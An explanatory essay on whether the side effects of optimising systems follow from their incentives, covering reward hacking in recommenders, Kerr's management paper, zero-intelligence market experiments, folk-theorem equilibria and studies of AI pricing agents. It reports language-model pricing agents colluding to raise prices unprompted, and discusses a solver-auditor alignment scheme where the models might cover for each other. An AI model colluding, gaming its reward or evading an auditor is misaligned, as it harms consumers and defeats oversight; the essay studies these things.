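# Rules, incentives and outcomes: can the side effects of an optimising system be predicted from its incentives?

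## What rules, incentives, goals and side effects are

An optimising system is one whose behaviour shifts toward whatever raises some number. Examples include a company that promotes the managers with the best quarterly earnings and a computer program that engineers adjust many thousands of times to improve its result on a test. Such systems sometimes do harm that nobody asked for. A common explanation, in both management and machine learning, is that the harm comes from the number rather than from anyone's intentions, because the number rewarded something its designers did not want and the system came to produce more of it. The claim that anyone who studies the rewards can predict the harm is a separate one, and distinguishing it from the explanation requires some vocabulary.

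### A news site and its clicks

A news website might use a recommender, a program that chooses which headline each visitor sees first. The recommender's makers say they want informed readers, but they measure clicks and adjust the program to get more of them.

The *rules* of this situation are what everyone in it can do and what follows from each combination of moves. The program can show any headline in stock. A visitor can click, scroll past or leave, and a click opens the story and earns the owner an advertising fee. The rules do not depend on anyone's preferences. A player's *payoff* is how much an outcome is worth to that player. The owner's payoff comes from the fee, and the visitor's comes from a good read.

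The *score* is the quantity used to train or select the system, in this case clicks. Engineers also call it reward, loss or accuracy, and for a firm it may be profit. The *stated goal* is what the makers say or intend, here informed readers, and the score may capture only part of it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a similar recommender and gives the usual reason for this gap. Advertising revenue is easy to measure, the quality of people's engagement is costly to measure, and a community's well-being is extremely hard to measure.

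There is an *incentive* for a behaviour to the extent that it would raise the player's payoff or the system's score, which depends on the rules as much as on the score. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) treats incentives as the joint product of an objective and an environment. In its example, a program that learns to play Pong, the early video game of table tennis, has an incentive to send the ball where the opponent cannot reach it, and another to find out where those places are. The designers need not write either into the objective. The paper also gives an exact test for an incentive to observe a fact. A system has this incentive if the best expected score it could reach with that fact in view is strictly higher than the best it could reach without it. The comparison does not require looking inside the system. Likewise,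 the news site's system can have an incentive to shock visitors without any code instructing it to, but the same score would give no such incentive if the site stocked only tide tables.

An incentive is different from a goal, which is something somebody aims at, and from a *motive*, which is whatever inside an agent moves it to act. Suppose the makers write a hundred fixed ranking formulas at random, run each for a week and keep the one that drew the most clicks. The winner may well favour scandal. None of the formulas had clicks as a goal or contained any representation of them, but there was still an incentive to draw clicks, because the makers chose the winner that way. People often act against an incentive, as when an editor leads with a dull, important report because she thinks readers ought to know about it, and loses clicks by doing so.

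A *side effect* is a change that is not part of the stated goal, such as visitors becoming more afraid of their neighbours. Not every side effect is harmful. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. For example, a headline that looks like the button for closing the page would get many clicks, mostly from people trying to leave. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use "negative side effects" for harms that come from what the designers left out of the objective, and "reward hacking" for the use of loopholes in what they put in, though in practice the two overlap.

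### How the score gets into the behaviour

A *policy* is a system's learned mapping from situations to actions. The recommender's policy gives each headline a probability based on what the program has recorded about the visitor. The *learning process* is the procedure that changes or selects a system according to its score. The contest among a hundred formulas is a crude example.

Reinforcement learning is a more refined family of such procedures. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as a loop in which an agent observes its surroundings, its policy picks an action, the environment returns a new observation, and a reward function assigns a number to the action in that situation. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. The agent tries actions without being told which are right, and the learning process makes those that led to high reward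 more frequent. The user has to supply the reward function. Murphy notes that if the user specifies it badly, the agent may maximise the reward and still fail to do what the user wanted.

Most modern systems hold their policy in a set of adjustable numbers, the parameters, which textbooks write as $\theta$. Let $J(\theta)$ be the total score that the policy can expect to collect. The gradient of $J$ is the direction of change in the parameters that would raise the score fastest, and for a system of this kind that is exactly what "incentive gradient" means. The policy gradient theorem gives its form:

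$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{t}\,G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A_t\mid S_t)\big]$$

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) credits the theorem to Sutton and colleagues in 1999. It credits REINFORCE, the algorithm that estimates the gradient from the scores of actual runs, to Williams in 1992.

Here $S_t$ is the situation at step $t$ (this visitor, at this hour) and $A_t$ is the action, the headline that the program showed. $\pi_\theta(A_t\mid S_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to that headline, and the last factor, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A_t\mid S_t)$, is the change in the parameters that would make the same choice more likely next time. $G_t$ is the return, the score from step $t$ onward. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later amounts. At 0 only the next click counts, and near 1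 next month's clicks count almost as much as today's. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what happens when the current policy runs, and $\sum$ adds up the steps.

The formula averages, over actions, the adjustment that would make each action more probable, weighted by the score that followed. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) interprets the formula the same way. A positive return raises the action's probability and a negative return lowers it, so actions associated with high return become more likely.

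The formula has no term for the readers because the world's responses, including theirs, drop out of the gradient. The probability of a whole run is a long product in which the policy's choices alternate with the world's responses. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the terms for the world's responses do not depend on $\theta$, so their gradient is zero. Scores that arrived before an action also drop out because, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) shows, their contribution averages to zero. The formula therefore includes what the policy did and what scores came afterwards, but not what the designers intended.

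A small calculation makes this concrete. Say the site has two headlines, a sober one that one visitor in ten clicks and a shocking one that three in ten click. A single parameter sets the probability $p$ of showing the shocking one, through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. For this policy the last factor in the formula equals $1-p$ when the program shows the shocking headline and $-p$ when it shows the sober one. The gradient is

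$$p\cdot 0.3\,(1-p)\;-\;(1-p)\cdot 0.1\,p\;=\;0.2\,p(1-p).$$

At $p=\tfrac12$ the gradient is 0.05, and it is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so on average the program keeps moving toward the shocking headline. This holds even if only the sober story leaves anyone better informed, because that fact doesn't enter the calculation. The makers' stated goal doesn't enter it either, so the gradient is the same whether they say they want to inform readers or make them despair. The makers can change the gradient by changing the score. With a bonus of $b$ points for each click on the sober story, it becomes $(0.2-0.1b)\,p(1-p)$, which is negative when $b$ exceeds 2.

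REINFORCE's estimate of the gradient from a batch of runs is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average. Any one finite batch can still miss the true gradient, so an unusual afternoon of clicks can push the program in the wrong direction. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* notes that the variance of the estimate can be high.

### The argument, and the forecast that people attach to it

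With these terms the argument about harm runs as follows.

1. The score rewards some behaviour that the designers do not want.
2. The learning process moves the system toward whatever the score rewards.
3. The trained system keeps behaving that way in use.

So harmful side effects arise, whatever the stated goal.

The formula shows that once the score is fixed, the stated goal makes no difference to the gradient. The words "whatever the stated goal" can also be read as a stronger claim, that every goal the makers might state would leave them with a score that rewards something unwanted. The formula does not show this, since a score that captured the whole goal would make step 1 false. The general conclusion needs a further argument that scores are nearly always incomplete and that incompleteness does damage. A set of theorems addresses this, under conditions of their own.

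The other steps are open to question too. An incentive can be hidden, meaning that it exists but a given learning process does not respond to it. On step 3, Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, but need not become the trained system's goal. If so, the record of clicks alone is not enough to predict what the recommender will do in an unfamiliar situation.

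Suppose all three steps hold anyway. People often confuse the conclusion with the stronger claim that anyone who knows the incentives can predict *which* side effects will occur. The stronger claim is true of the site with two headlines, because anyone who knew the two click rates could predict the shocking front page.

If the site has four headlines, its incentives alone no longer determine which one takes over the front page. One headline is sober, and one visitor in ten clicks it. Of the others, one frightens people, one passes on gossip, and one sets half the town against the other half. Three visitors in ten click each of these, and each leaves its readers worse informed. The gradient favours all three over the sober story, but they score equally, so which one takes over depends on the starting probabilities and on which headline happened to draw clicks in the early batches. If twenty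 towns each ran a copy of this program, every one of them could end up badly informed, as the argument says, but an observer with perfect knowledge of the incentives could not predict which towns would get the divisive headline.

Some effects are not among the incentives. If a man in one of the gossip stories loses his job, his dismissal brings in no clicks, so even a complete list of incentives would leave it out. Predicting it would require knowing something about his employer. Knowing the score is also not enough to know the incentives, because they depend on how readers respond, and before launch the makers may not know that three in ten will click on a feud. The observer can still predict with some confidence that the sober story will lose ground, which may be all a cautious editor needs to know.

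### Kerr's folly

The best-known statement of the complaint is a management paper, Steven Kerr's *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1975, updated in 1995). Kerr first observes that most organisms find out which activities are rewarded and do those, often doing little else. He then gives many cases in which the rewarded behaviour is one that the rewarder is trying to discourage.

The most instructive example is the claims division of an American insurance company. The firm wanted accurate payments and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they were underpaid but mostly kept quiet when they were overpaid, and new staff soon picked up the norm "When in doubt, pay it out!" Outstanding work earned a 5 per cent rise and adequate work 4 per cent, but three absences in six months cost an employee the whole rise. The firm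 got attendance rather than performance, and did not reliably get even attendance, because it counted absences rather than days missed. A worker close to a third absence could keep the rise by prolonging the second until the first was more than six months old. This is reward hacking, and it depended on a detail of the rules that few people would have picked out from the firm's pay policy alone.

Kerr's evidence is uneven. He reports that in Broward County, Florida, court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 for finding a person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent, and that 570 of the 598 proceedings completed in 1993 ended in a finding of incapacity. That rate is high, but he gives no other rate to compare it with, and perhaps families went to court only in clear cases. He also compares American soldiers in the Second World War, who went home when the war was won, with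 those in Vietnam, who went home when their tour of duty ended, and attributes much of the disobedience in Vietnam to that difference. The comparison fits his argument well because the stated goal, to win, was the same in both wars, but the wars differed in many other ways. All these explanations were also made after the event, which is easier than forecasting. Kerr expects managers who look into what they are rewarding to be surprised by what they find.

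Kerr also allows that formal rewards do not determine everything. Some soldiers are patriotic and some employees care about their work, though he says the rewarder is then only "a fortunate bystander". *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises much of the accounting literature after Kerr for treating measurement and reward as sufficient to produce the behaviour a firm wants. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, defend the practice Kerr called folly, arguing that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once. Kerr himself lists hypocrisy as one cause of the practice, since the rewarder sometimes wants the behaviour being rewarded and only claims not to. So somebody at the top may have been content with a harm that the stated goal did not call for.

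AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, has a version of the same problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe it in economists' terms, with the designer as the principal and the AI system as an agent whose objective differs from the designer's. But rewards affect the behaviour of people and AI systems differently. Kerr's insurance clerks knew the bonus rules, or heard about them from colleagues, and acted in their own interest, though a conscientious clerk could decline to. The recommender does not need to know or care about its score, because the learning process changes its parameters directly.

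## Whether rules or incentives settle the outcome of a game

The insurance firm in Kerr's paper could have stopped its clerks from prolonging their absences by changing either the way it counted absences or the reward. Economists call this kind of situation a *game*, meaning that what each party gets depends on the others' choices as well as its own. They disagree about how far the rules of a game decide its outcome independently of what the players stand to gain.

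### Markets full of random traders

Smith (2010), in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science*, a paper first published in 1982, divides an economic system into an environment, an institution and behaviour. The environment is what people own, what they can produce and what they want. The institution fixes which messages they can send, such as bids, and how those messages become trades and payments. Behaviour is how each person gets from wants to messages. If person $i$ has circumstances $e_i$, then under institution $I$

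$$m_i=\beta_i(e_i\mid I),\qquad x=h_I(m_1,\dots,m_n),$$

where $m_i$ is the message, $\beta_i$ the person's behaviour and $x$ the outcome. Smith's institution is close to what "rules" means here, the payoffs sit inside $e_i$, and $\beta_i$ is a policy. The rules enter twice, because they turn messages into outcomes and also affect which messages people send. The payoffs enter only through behaviour, so if messages hardly depended on what people wanted, payoffs would hardly matter.

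Smith's method lets an experimenter vary one part and hold the others fixed. The experimenter tells a buyer that a token is worth 90 to her and later pays her 90 minus whatever she spent on it. This fixes how her payoff depends on the price, so the experimenter can change the trading rules without changing that. Gjerstad and Shachat describe the best-known pair of results in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. Edward Chamberlin reported in 1948 that when buyers and sellers met at random and haggled, prices fluctuated and the traders missed part of the available gains. In 1962 Smith had traders announce their bids and asks to everyone, in what is called a continuous double auction, and prices soon approached the level at which supply equals demand.

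In the same year Gary Becker showed that the standard textbook result, that demand falls as the price rises, can hold even when buyers do not reason at all. Suppose shoppers each have 100 to spend and split it at random between bread and everything else. At a price of 2, a shopper can buy at most 50 loaves, and the average shopper buys 25. At a price of 4, the most is 25 and the average is 12.5. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, quotes Becker's conclusion that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". However, Becker did not study how the price itself forms. He assumed an idealised auction and left out real trading rules, as Sunder (2023) points out in *The importance of structural rationality*.

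In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder ran Smith's double auction with computer programs that chose prices at random. The experiment grew out of a course on computerised trading that Sunder designed after the 1987 stock market crash. His students traded by hand and then wrote programs to trade for them. When they asked him to enter his own program, he and Gode wrote one whose strategy took a single line of code. Each market had six buyers and six sellers. Each seller's program asked a random price between its cost and 200, and each buyer's program bid a random price between 0 and the unit's value to it. Gode and Sunder called these programs, which had no memory and did not learn, "zero-intelligence" traders. They also ran a version without the budget rule, in which a program could bid more than a unit was worth to it or sell below cost.

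Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the traders' gains as a share of the largest gains possible. Ladley's *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (2012) reports that markets of business students and markets of budget-limited random traders both came close to 99 per cent. Without the budget rule, random traders reached no more than about 90 per cent, and their prices did not settle. Sunder recalls that he and Gode spent months looking for the mistake in their software and found plenty of bugs, but none that changed the result.

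An example from Tubaro helps show where the efficiency comes from. Five buyers will pay at most 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 for one unit each, and five sellers need at least 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The total gain is largest when the three buyers who will pay most trade with the three cheapest sellers, which gives $24-9=15$. If all ten people trade, the total gain is only $30-25=5$, whoever trades with whom. Random traders with no budget rule will tend toward that result, since they accept losses. The budget rule alone does not prevent it, because the buyer at 10 could trade with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on, for a total gain of 5 with nobody losing.

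The buyers who value the good most and the sellers with the lowest costs tend to trade early, because only the highest bid and the lowest ask count at any moment in the auction, and a random bid below 10 is usually higher than a random bid below 2. Once those three pairs have traded, the remaining buyers can pay at most 4 and 2 while the remaining sellers need at least 9 and 7, so the budget rule prevents further trades. That order of trading isn't guaranteed, and in a simple model that Gode and Sunder solved exactly, many traders who ought to stay out could reduce expected efficiency to about 80 per cent.

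The case for rules looks weaker for prices than for the outcomes discussed so far. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) shows that the average price among random traders can differ widely from the theoretical price when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that probability theory predicts the gap. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every seller has a cost of 50 and sellers outnumber buyers. Competition should bring the price down to 50. But random sellers never ask less than 50 and nearly always ask more, so the average price must stay above 50 however long the market runs. When Cliff and Bruten gave their traders a very simple form of learning, prices came much closer to those of human markets.

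Gjerstad and Shachat doubt that prices converge even in the favourable cases. In their comparison, the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for traders with a simple rule for learning which offers others accept. Gode and Sunder counted prices as converging partly because the last trades of a period fall near the predicted level, but the range is wide again at the start of the next period.

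Gjerstad and Shachat's more damaging objection is to the budget rule. It stopped buyers in the simulation from bidding more than the good was worth to them, which no market organiser knows. An organiser can reasonably stop buyers from bidding more money than they have, but to enforce the simulation's rule, Gjerstad and Shachat write, somebody would have to interrogate buyers about their values and confiscate their spare cash. They conclude that the constraint describes traders' behaviour, namely their refusal to make a loss. Tubaro reaches a similar view, placing the random traders somewhere between maximising and having no intelligence.

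In Smith's notation, the disagreement is about whether the cap is a rule or part of $\beta_i$. In the simulation it was strictly a rule, because the software made a losing bid impossible. In most real markets it would belong to $\beta_i$, and a trader would keep to it to avoid losing money. Gjerstad and Shachat themselves once allowed, in *The General Equilibrium Structure of Bargaining Models and Market Experiments* (2000), that some markets might impose something similar through bonds or letters of credit. That paper also identifies settings in which random traders waste much of the possible gain, for instance where production has economies of scale and each trade involves just two parties and one unit. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduces the 1993 result but finds that it depends heavily on a detail of the trading protocol that earlier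 readers had missed.

The experiment therefore supports a weaker claim than its slogan. In a double auction where traders avoid losses, efficiency hardly depends on how clever or greedy they are. But efficiency falls without this minimal self-interest, and even with it, the price of any given trade depends on learning. So when traders avoid losses, the rules largely determine the total gains from trade, but not what a particular buyer pays.

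### A rule that nobody gains by keeping

The software in Gode and Sunder's market could make a forbidden move impossible. Most of what people call rules can only change the consequences of a move, and only to the extent that somebody enforces them. A city may reserve a lane for buses and fine other drivers 60 pounds for using it, but they can still enter it. If the city catches one intruder in a hundred, the expected fine is 60 pence, and a driver who would pay more than that to save five minutes gains by using the lane.

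Douglass North, in *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990), defined institutions as "the rules of the game in a society", including informal customs as well as laws. He knew that enforcement was costly and imperfect, and he treated it as part of what makes an institution work. But if the rules explain how drivers behave, something must still explain why the police hand out fines. If a second rule tells them to, we then have to explain why they follow that rule.

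A rival tradition identifies an institution with an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. On this view, the bus lane is an institution when drivers stay out because the police fine those who enter, and the police do so because their superiors, wages or pride make it worthwhile. The pattern lasts because nobody gains by acting differently. A bus lane that exists in law but is ignored in practice does not count as an institution.

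Elinor Ostrom found the same difference in the field. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) and later work, she separated rules in form, which are written in legislation or regulations, from rules in use, which people actually follow, monitor and enforce. One of her cases is the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where fishers had fought over the best spots. They named the spots, drew lots for them each September and then moved every boat one spot along each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The scheme needed little outside policing because the fishers had an incentive to enforce it themselves. A fisher whose turn it was at a good spot went there early and would find any intruder, and the others backed him because they wanted the same protection when their turn came.

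Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala (2015), in *Institutions, rules, and equilibria*, try to join the two accounts by treating institutions as rules in equilibrium. A rule states a strategy that people already have reason to follow as long as others do, and stating it tells newcomers what to expect. On 3 September 1967, for example, Swedish drivers moved from the left side of the road to the right. Both conventions were equilibria, since nobody wants to drive on the side that everyone else is avoiding, and the payoffs were about the same either way. Only the written rule changed, along with drivers' confidence that everyone else had heard of it. A written rule can thus decide which of several self-sustaining patterns people follow, even though such a rule can have almost no effect when it asks them to act against their interest.

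The claim that people ignore a rule nobody gains by keeping needs qualifying, because many drivers stay out of a bus lane even when it is unwatched. An economist can say that these drivers avoid a guilty conscience and count that as a gain, but if economists add such a gain whenever people keep a rule, they can explain any behaviour and so can't predict it. The claim is informative only when the payoffs are based on evidence other than the behaviour they are meant to explain.

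### The same game with several outcomes

Sweden's drivers had two equilibria to choose from. Repeated games usually have far more, even when a single round has only one.

Two shops sell the same product and set their prices every week. If both keep the price high, each earns 3. If both cut it, each earns 1. If only one cuts, it takes the customers and earns 5 while the other earns 0. In a single week, cutting pays better whatever the rival does: a shop that cuts earns 5 instead of 3 if its rival keeps the price high, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival cuts. So both cut and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had kept the price high. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, and game theorists call keeping the price high "cooperation".

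Now let the weeks go on with no known end, and let each shop count next week's money at a fraction $\gamma$ of this week's, the same discount as in the gradient formula. Suppose each shop keeps its price high until the other cuts, and after that cuts for ever. A shop that goes along earns 3 every week, which is worth $3/(1-\gamma)$ today. A shop that cuts earns 5 once and 1 a week from then on. Going along is at least as good when

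$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\;\ge\;5+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{5-3}{5-1}=0.5.$$

With $\gamma=0.6$, the shop's discounted total is 7.5 if it keeps its price high and 6.5 if it cuts, so it keeps its price high. With $\gamma=0.4$, the totals are 5 and about 5.67, so it cuts. The threat is credible because once both shops are cutting, a shop that raised its price alone would earn 0 instead of 1.

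That last fact also means that permanent cutting is an equilibrium at every $\gamma$. So from 0.5 upward the same rules and payoffs support both permanent high prices and permanent low ones. They also support other arrangements, such as taking turns, where one shop undercuts in odd weeks and the other in even weeks, and both return to permanent cutting if either breaks the pattern. A shop whose turn it is to earn nothing expects 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, which is worth $5\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, but could get 1 a week by refusing. Taking turns is worth more once $\gamma$ passes 0.25, so some shops too impatient to sustain steady high prices could still take turns.

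The general result is the *folk theorem*, so called because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. The standard form, which Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986, applies to a game that repeats without end and in which the players can see one another's past moves. If the players are patient enough, some equilibrium delivers any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than the minimum the others could hold it to. With more than two players, the theorem needs a further technical condition. For the two shops the minimum is 1, because a shop can always cut its price. One shop's long-run average can therefore be anything from just above 1 to just below $4\tfrac13$, which is what it could earn if its rival did barely better than in a price war.

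The theorem does not apply if both shops know which week is the last. They will cut prices that week, so they have no reason to hold back the week before, and so on back to the first week. Keeping prices high is also harder when shops cannot see each other's prices. But where the theorem's conditions hold, an observer who knew the rules, the payoffs and the players' patience exactly could predict little more than that nobody will average less than 1. The outcome then depends on other factors, such as custom or a private conversation among people, or, often, the learning process among programs.

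### Programs that set prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave a simulated market of this kind to *Q-learning*, an old and simple type of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. After taking action $a$ in situation $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in situation $s'$, it moves one entry part of the way toward what it has just observed:

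$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big].$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The program usually takes the action with the highest entry, and occasionally tries another at random. The programs could see the previous round's prices but could not send messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, their profits were typically 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both raised their prices again over the next several rounds. This is roughly the pattern of threat and punishment that sustains the high-price equilibrium, though it is milder than permanent punishment.

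Incentives alone may not explain this result. Both programs made more money, but low prices were also an equilibrium in that market, and a different learner might have reached them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes (2022) tested how much the outcome depends on the learner by keeping the market the same and changing only how the program updates its table. One version learned only from the price it had charged. The other also calculated what it would have earned at every other price, given what the rival did, and updated all the entries. When the programs put no weight on future profits, the second version arrived at competitive prices, while the first could end up close to the monopoly price.

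Threats can't explain high prices when a program gives the future zero weight ($\gamma=0$), because next week's punishment doesn't affect its choice now, and high prices are not an equilibrium of the two shops' game. The same game can show the likely mechanism. Suppose each shop keeps one estimate for the high price and one for cutting, and moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result ($\alpha=0.1$). Both shops currently charge the high price and value it at 3, but still value cutting at 1.2 because of an earlier price war. Undercutting would now bring 5, but a program that learns only from its own actions has no record of that. If it experiments once, its estimate for cutting rises to $0.9\times1.2+0.1\times5=1.58$, still below 3, so it returns to the high price. It would take seven such experiments for it to switch to cutting, and programs of this kind usually experiment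 less over time. The program that fills in results for actions it didn't take counts the 5 every round, and starts cutting after seven rounds. Its rival does the same, and both end up with 1.

The incentive to undercut was always present, but it was hidden, in the first section's sense, for one of the two learning processes. An economist who knew the market perfectly would have forecast low prices and been wrong about half the programs.

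More recent experiments replace Q-learning with language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model doesn't need hundreds of thousands of practice rounds, because it can already read past prices and propose a new one. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put such models into the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each round, a model received its past prices and profits, along with notes it had written to itself, and chose a price. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, although the models had not been instructed to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes itself as the first experimental study of such collusion among pricing agents built on language models.

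Fish and her co-authors also varied the instructions. Both versions asked for the highest long-run profit, but one added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more units, and the other warned against undermining profitability. Prices were higher with the warning. The researchers also found concerns about price wars in the models' written plans. The gradient formula has no term for the designers' words, but a language model receives those words as input, so a phrase can change the price even when the market and the payoffs stay the same.

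The results go beyond price levels. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which language models ran firms that sold several goods over many rounds. With lasting memory and no direct communication, the firms divided the market, each specialising in particular goods. Dividing the market has much the same appeal for firms as taking turns, and the folk theorem likewise allows it but does not predict it.

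It is less clear how far these results apply to real markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) observes that most studies have identical or nearly identical agents compete in very simplified markets, while real firms use different systems and have different information. Its model and experiments suggest that high prices are harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other. If one of the two shops has $\gamma=0.7$ and the other 0.4, their average is above 0.5, but the impatient shop still gains by cutting its price, which is enough to end the arrangement. The question has some practical importance because Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set part of its domestic fares.

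### Alignment as the design of an equilibrium

If outcomes depend on rules, payoffs and learning together, a designer might try to arrange all three so that training produces a good outcome. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, propose this for *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want them to. They start from another Becker paper, from 1968, which treats offenders as weighing the gain from a crime against the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty. These offenders calculate, unlike the shoppers in Becker's other paper, who choose at random, but in both papers he looked for his explanation outside people's characters.

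In their model one AI system, the *solver*, answers questions, and another, the *auditor*, decides whether to send an answer for a thorough and expensive check. Let $p$ be the probability that the solver answers properly and $q$ the probability that the auditor orders a check. The solver receives $r_A$ for an answer that passes or goes unchecked and a lower amount $r_M$ when a check exposes a bad one. It also draws an extra benefit $\Omega$ from a bad answer, which stands for whatever earlier training did to favour confident guesses. The auditor receives $r_{\text{catch}}$ for exposing a bad answer, loses $r_{\text{fp}}$ for a false alarm and pays $r_{\text{audit}}$ for every check. Answering properly pays when

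$$q\,(r_A-r_M)>\Omega,$$

and checking pays when

$$r_{\text{catch}}-r_{\text{audit}}>p\,(r_{\text{catch}}+r_{\text{fp}}).$$

Each system's best move thus depends on the other's. If the solver always answered properly, checks would cost money and catch nothing, so the auditor would stop. With no checks, bad answers pay, and once there are enough bad answers checks pay again. Under the authors' assumptions no equilibrium has both systems doing the same thing every time. The only equilibrium has both of them mixing:

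$$p^*=\frac{r_{\text{catch}}-r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}}+r_{\text{fp}}},\qquad q^*=\frac{\Omega}{r_A-r_M}.$$

For example, let $r_A=1$, $r_M=-3$, $\Omega=1$, $r_{\text{catch}}=4$, $r_{\text{fp}}=1$ and $r_{\text{audit}}=1$. Then the solver answers properly 60 per cent of the time and the auditor checks 25 per cent of the answers. If the penalty is made much harsher, with $r_M=-7$, the solver still answers properly 60 per cent of the time, but the auditor checks half as often, because a smaller risk of a bigger penalty deters just as well. A designer who looked only at the solver's incentives would miss that the way to get better answers is to reward the auditor more. Raising $r_{\text{catch}}$ to 9 increases $p^*$ to 80 per cent.

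The equilibrium is also a poor target. Agarwal and colleagues note that it is generally not a stable attractor, so two systems that learn in small steps need not settle there, and that the models may be unable to reach some combinations of $p$ and $q$ whatever their parameters. The designer would most like a solver that always answers properly and an auditor that rarely spends money on checks, but that point is not an equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues therefore add a controller that keeps changing the rewards during training to hold the pair near it. The controller tries different sets of rewards, scores the resulting behaviour on the designer's own scale, and favours the sets that have done well.

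That scale can differ from the rewards. In their small demonstration, the designer values a correct answer that goes unflagged at 1, a caught error at 0.5, declining to answer at 0.1, a false alarm at −0.3 and an undetected error at −1. Under these values, how cautious the solver should be depends on the auditor. With no auditor, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 55 per cent, but with a perfect auditor it should always answer.

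For the main test they trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a solver that wrote programs while a second agent, the auditor, checked the code. They report up to 52 per cent fewer hallucinations, here meaning wrong solutions that the solver presents as right, than with their best alternatives. On a separate set of programming problems, the solver hallucinated 32 per cent less than one trained with a fixed right-or-wrong reward. Solvers trained without an auditor tended to decline nearly everything. These results are encouraging and fit the theory, but they come from one small model on one kind of task. The new scheme also gave the solver more detailed feedback than a bare right or wrong, which might account for some of the gain.

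The proposal assumes that some process can tell good answers from bad ones more often than not. In the basic model the resource-intensive check is always right, and an extension of the analysis allows for noisy verdicts. People can test code by running it, but there may be no comparable test for a forecast about the next decade or advice on a marriage. The designer must also be able to put a value on each outcome and measure it, so the gap between score and stated goal reappears one level up, in the controller. The solver and the auditor, which may be copies of the same model, might also learn to cover for each other. Setting their rewards jointly is intended to prevent this.

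Agarwal and colleagues also define incentives more narrowly than economists do. In their definition, a system has an incentive toward a behaviour only when the training signal makes that behaviour locally more probable. They therefore don't have to claim that a language model thinks about its rewards. The definition also means that a hidden incentive, like the one to undercut in Asker, Fershtman and Pakes's market, would not count as an incentive until some change in the training brought it out.

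## Why an incomplete score leads to harm whatever the stated goal

The controller that Agarwal and colleagues add to training is only as good as the values the designer assigns to outcomes. The first step of the argument about harm similarly depends on how much scores leave out and what effects those omissions have.

The evidence that scores leave things out is mostly practical. Nobody can list everything that matters in goals like informing the public or running a good school, and much of what people could list would take too much time or money to measure. A score can fully capture some goals, such as that of a chess player who only wants to win. Whether omissions do damage can be studied through mathematics as well as experience, and several theorems address it.

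### Ten reporters

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world as a list of $L$ attributes, such as revenue or community well-being, and assume that people want more of each. The *value* $U(s)$ of a state $s$ is how well it meets the stated goal. The score depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J<L$. The attributes draw on shared resources, so states must satisfy $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum level. An optimiser moves the world step by step through states that satisfy $C(s)\le 0$ toward the highest possible score.

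Suppose the news site from the first section employs ten reporters. Let $a$ be the number who write stories that draw clicks and $b$ the number who do slower, more informative work. Value is $\sqrt a+\sqrt b$, so each extra reporter on a task adds less than the one before. The score counts only $a$. At the start, one reporter works on each task and the other eight are idle.

| Reporters $(a,b)$ | Score | Value |
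|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the start | 1 | 2 |
| (9, 1), nobody idle | 9 | 4 |
| (10, 0), the highest score | 10 | 3.16 |
| (5, 5), the highest value | 5 | 4.47 |

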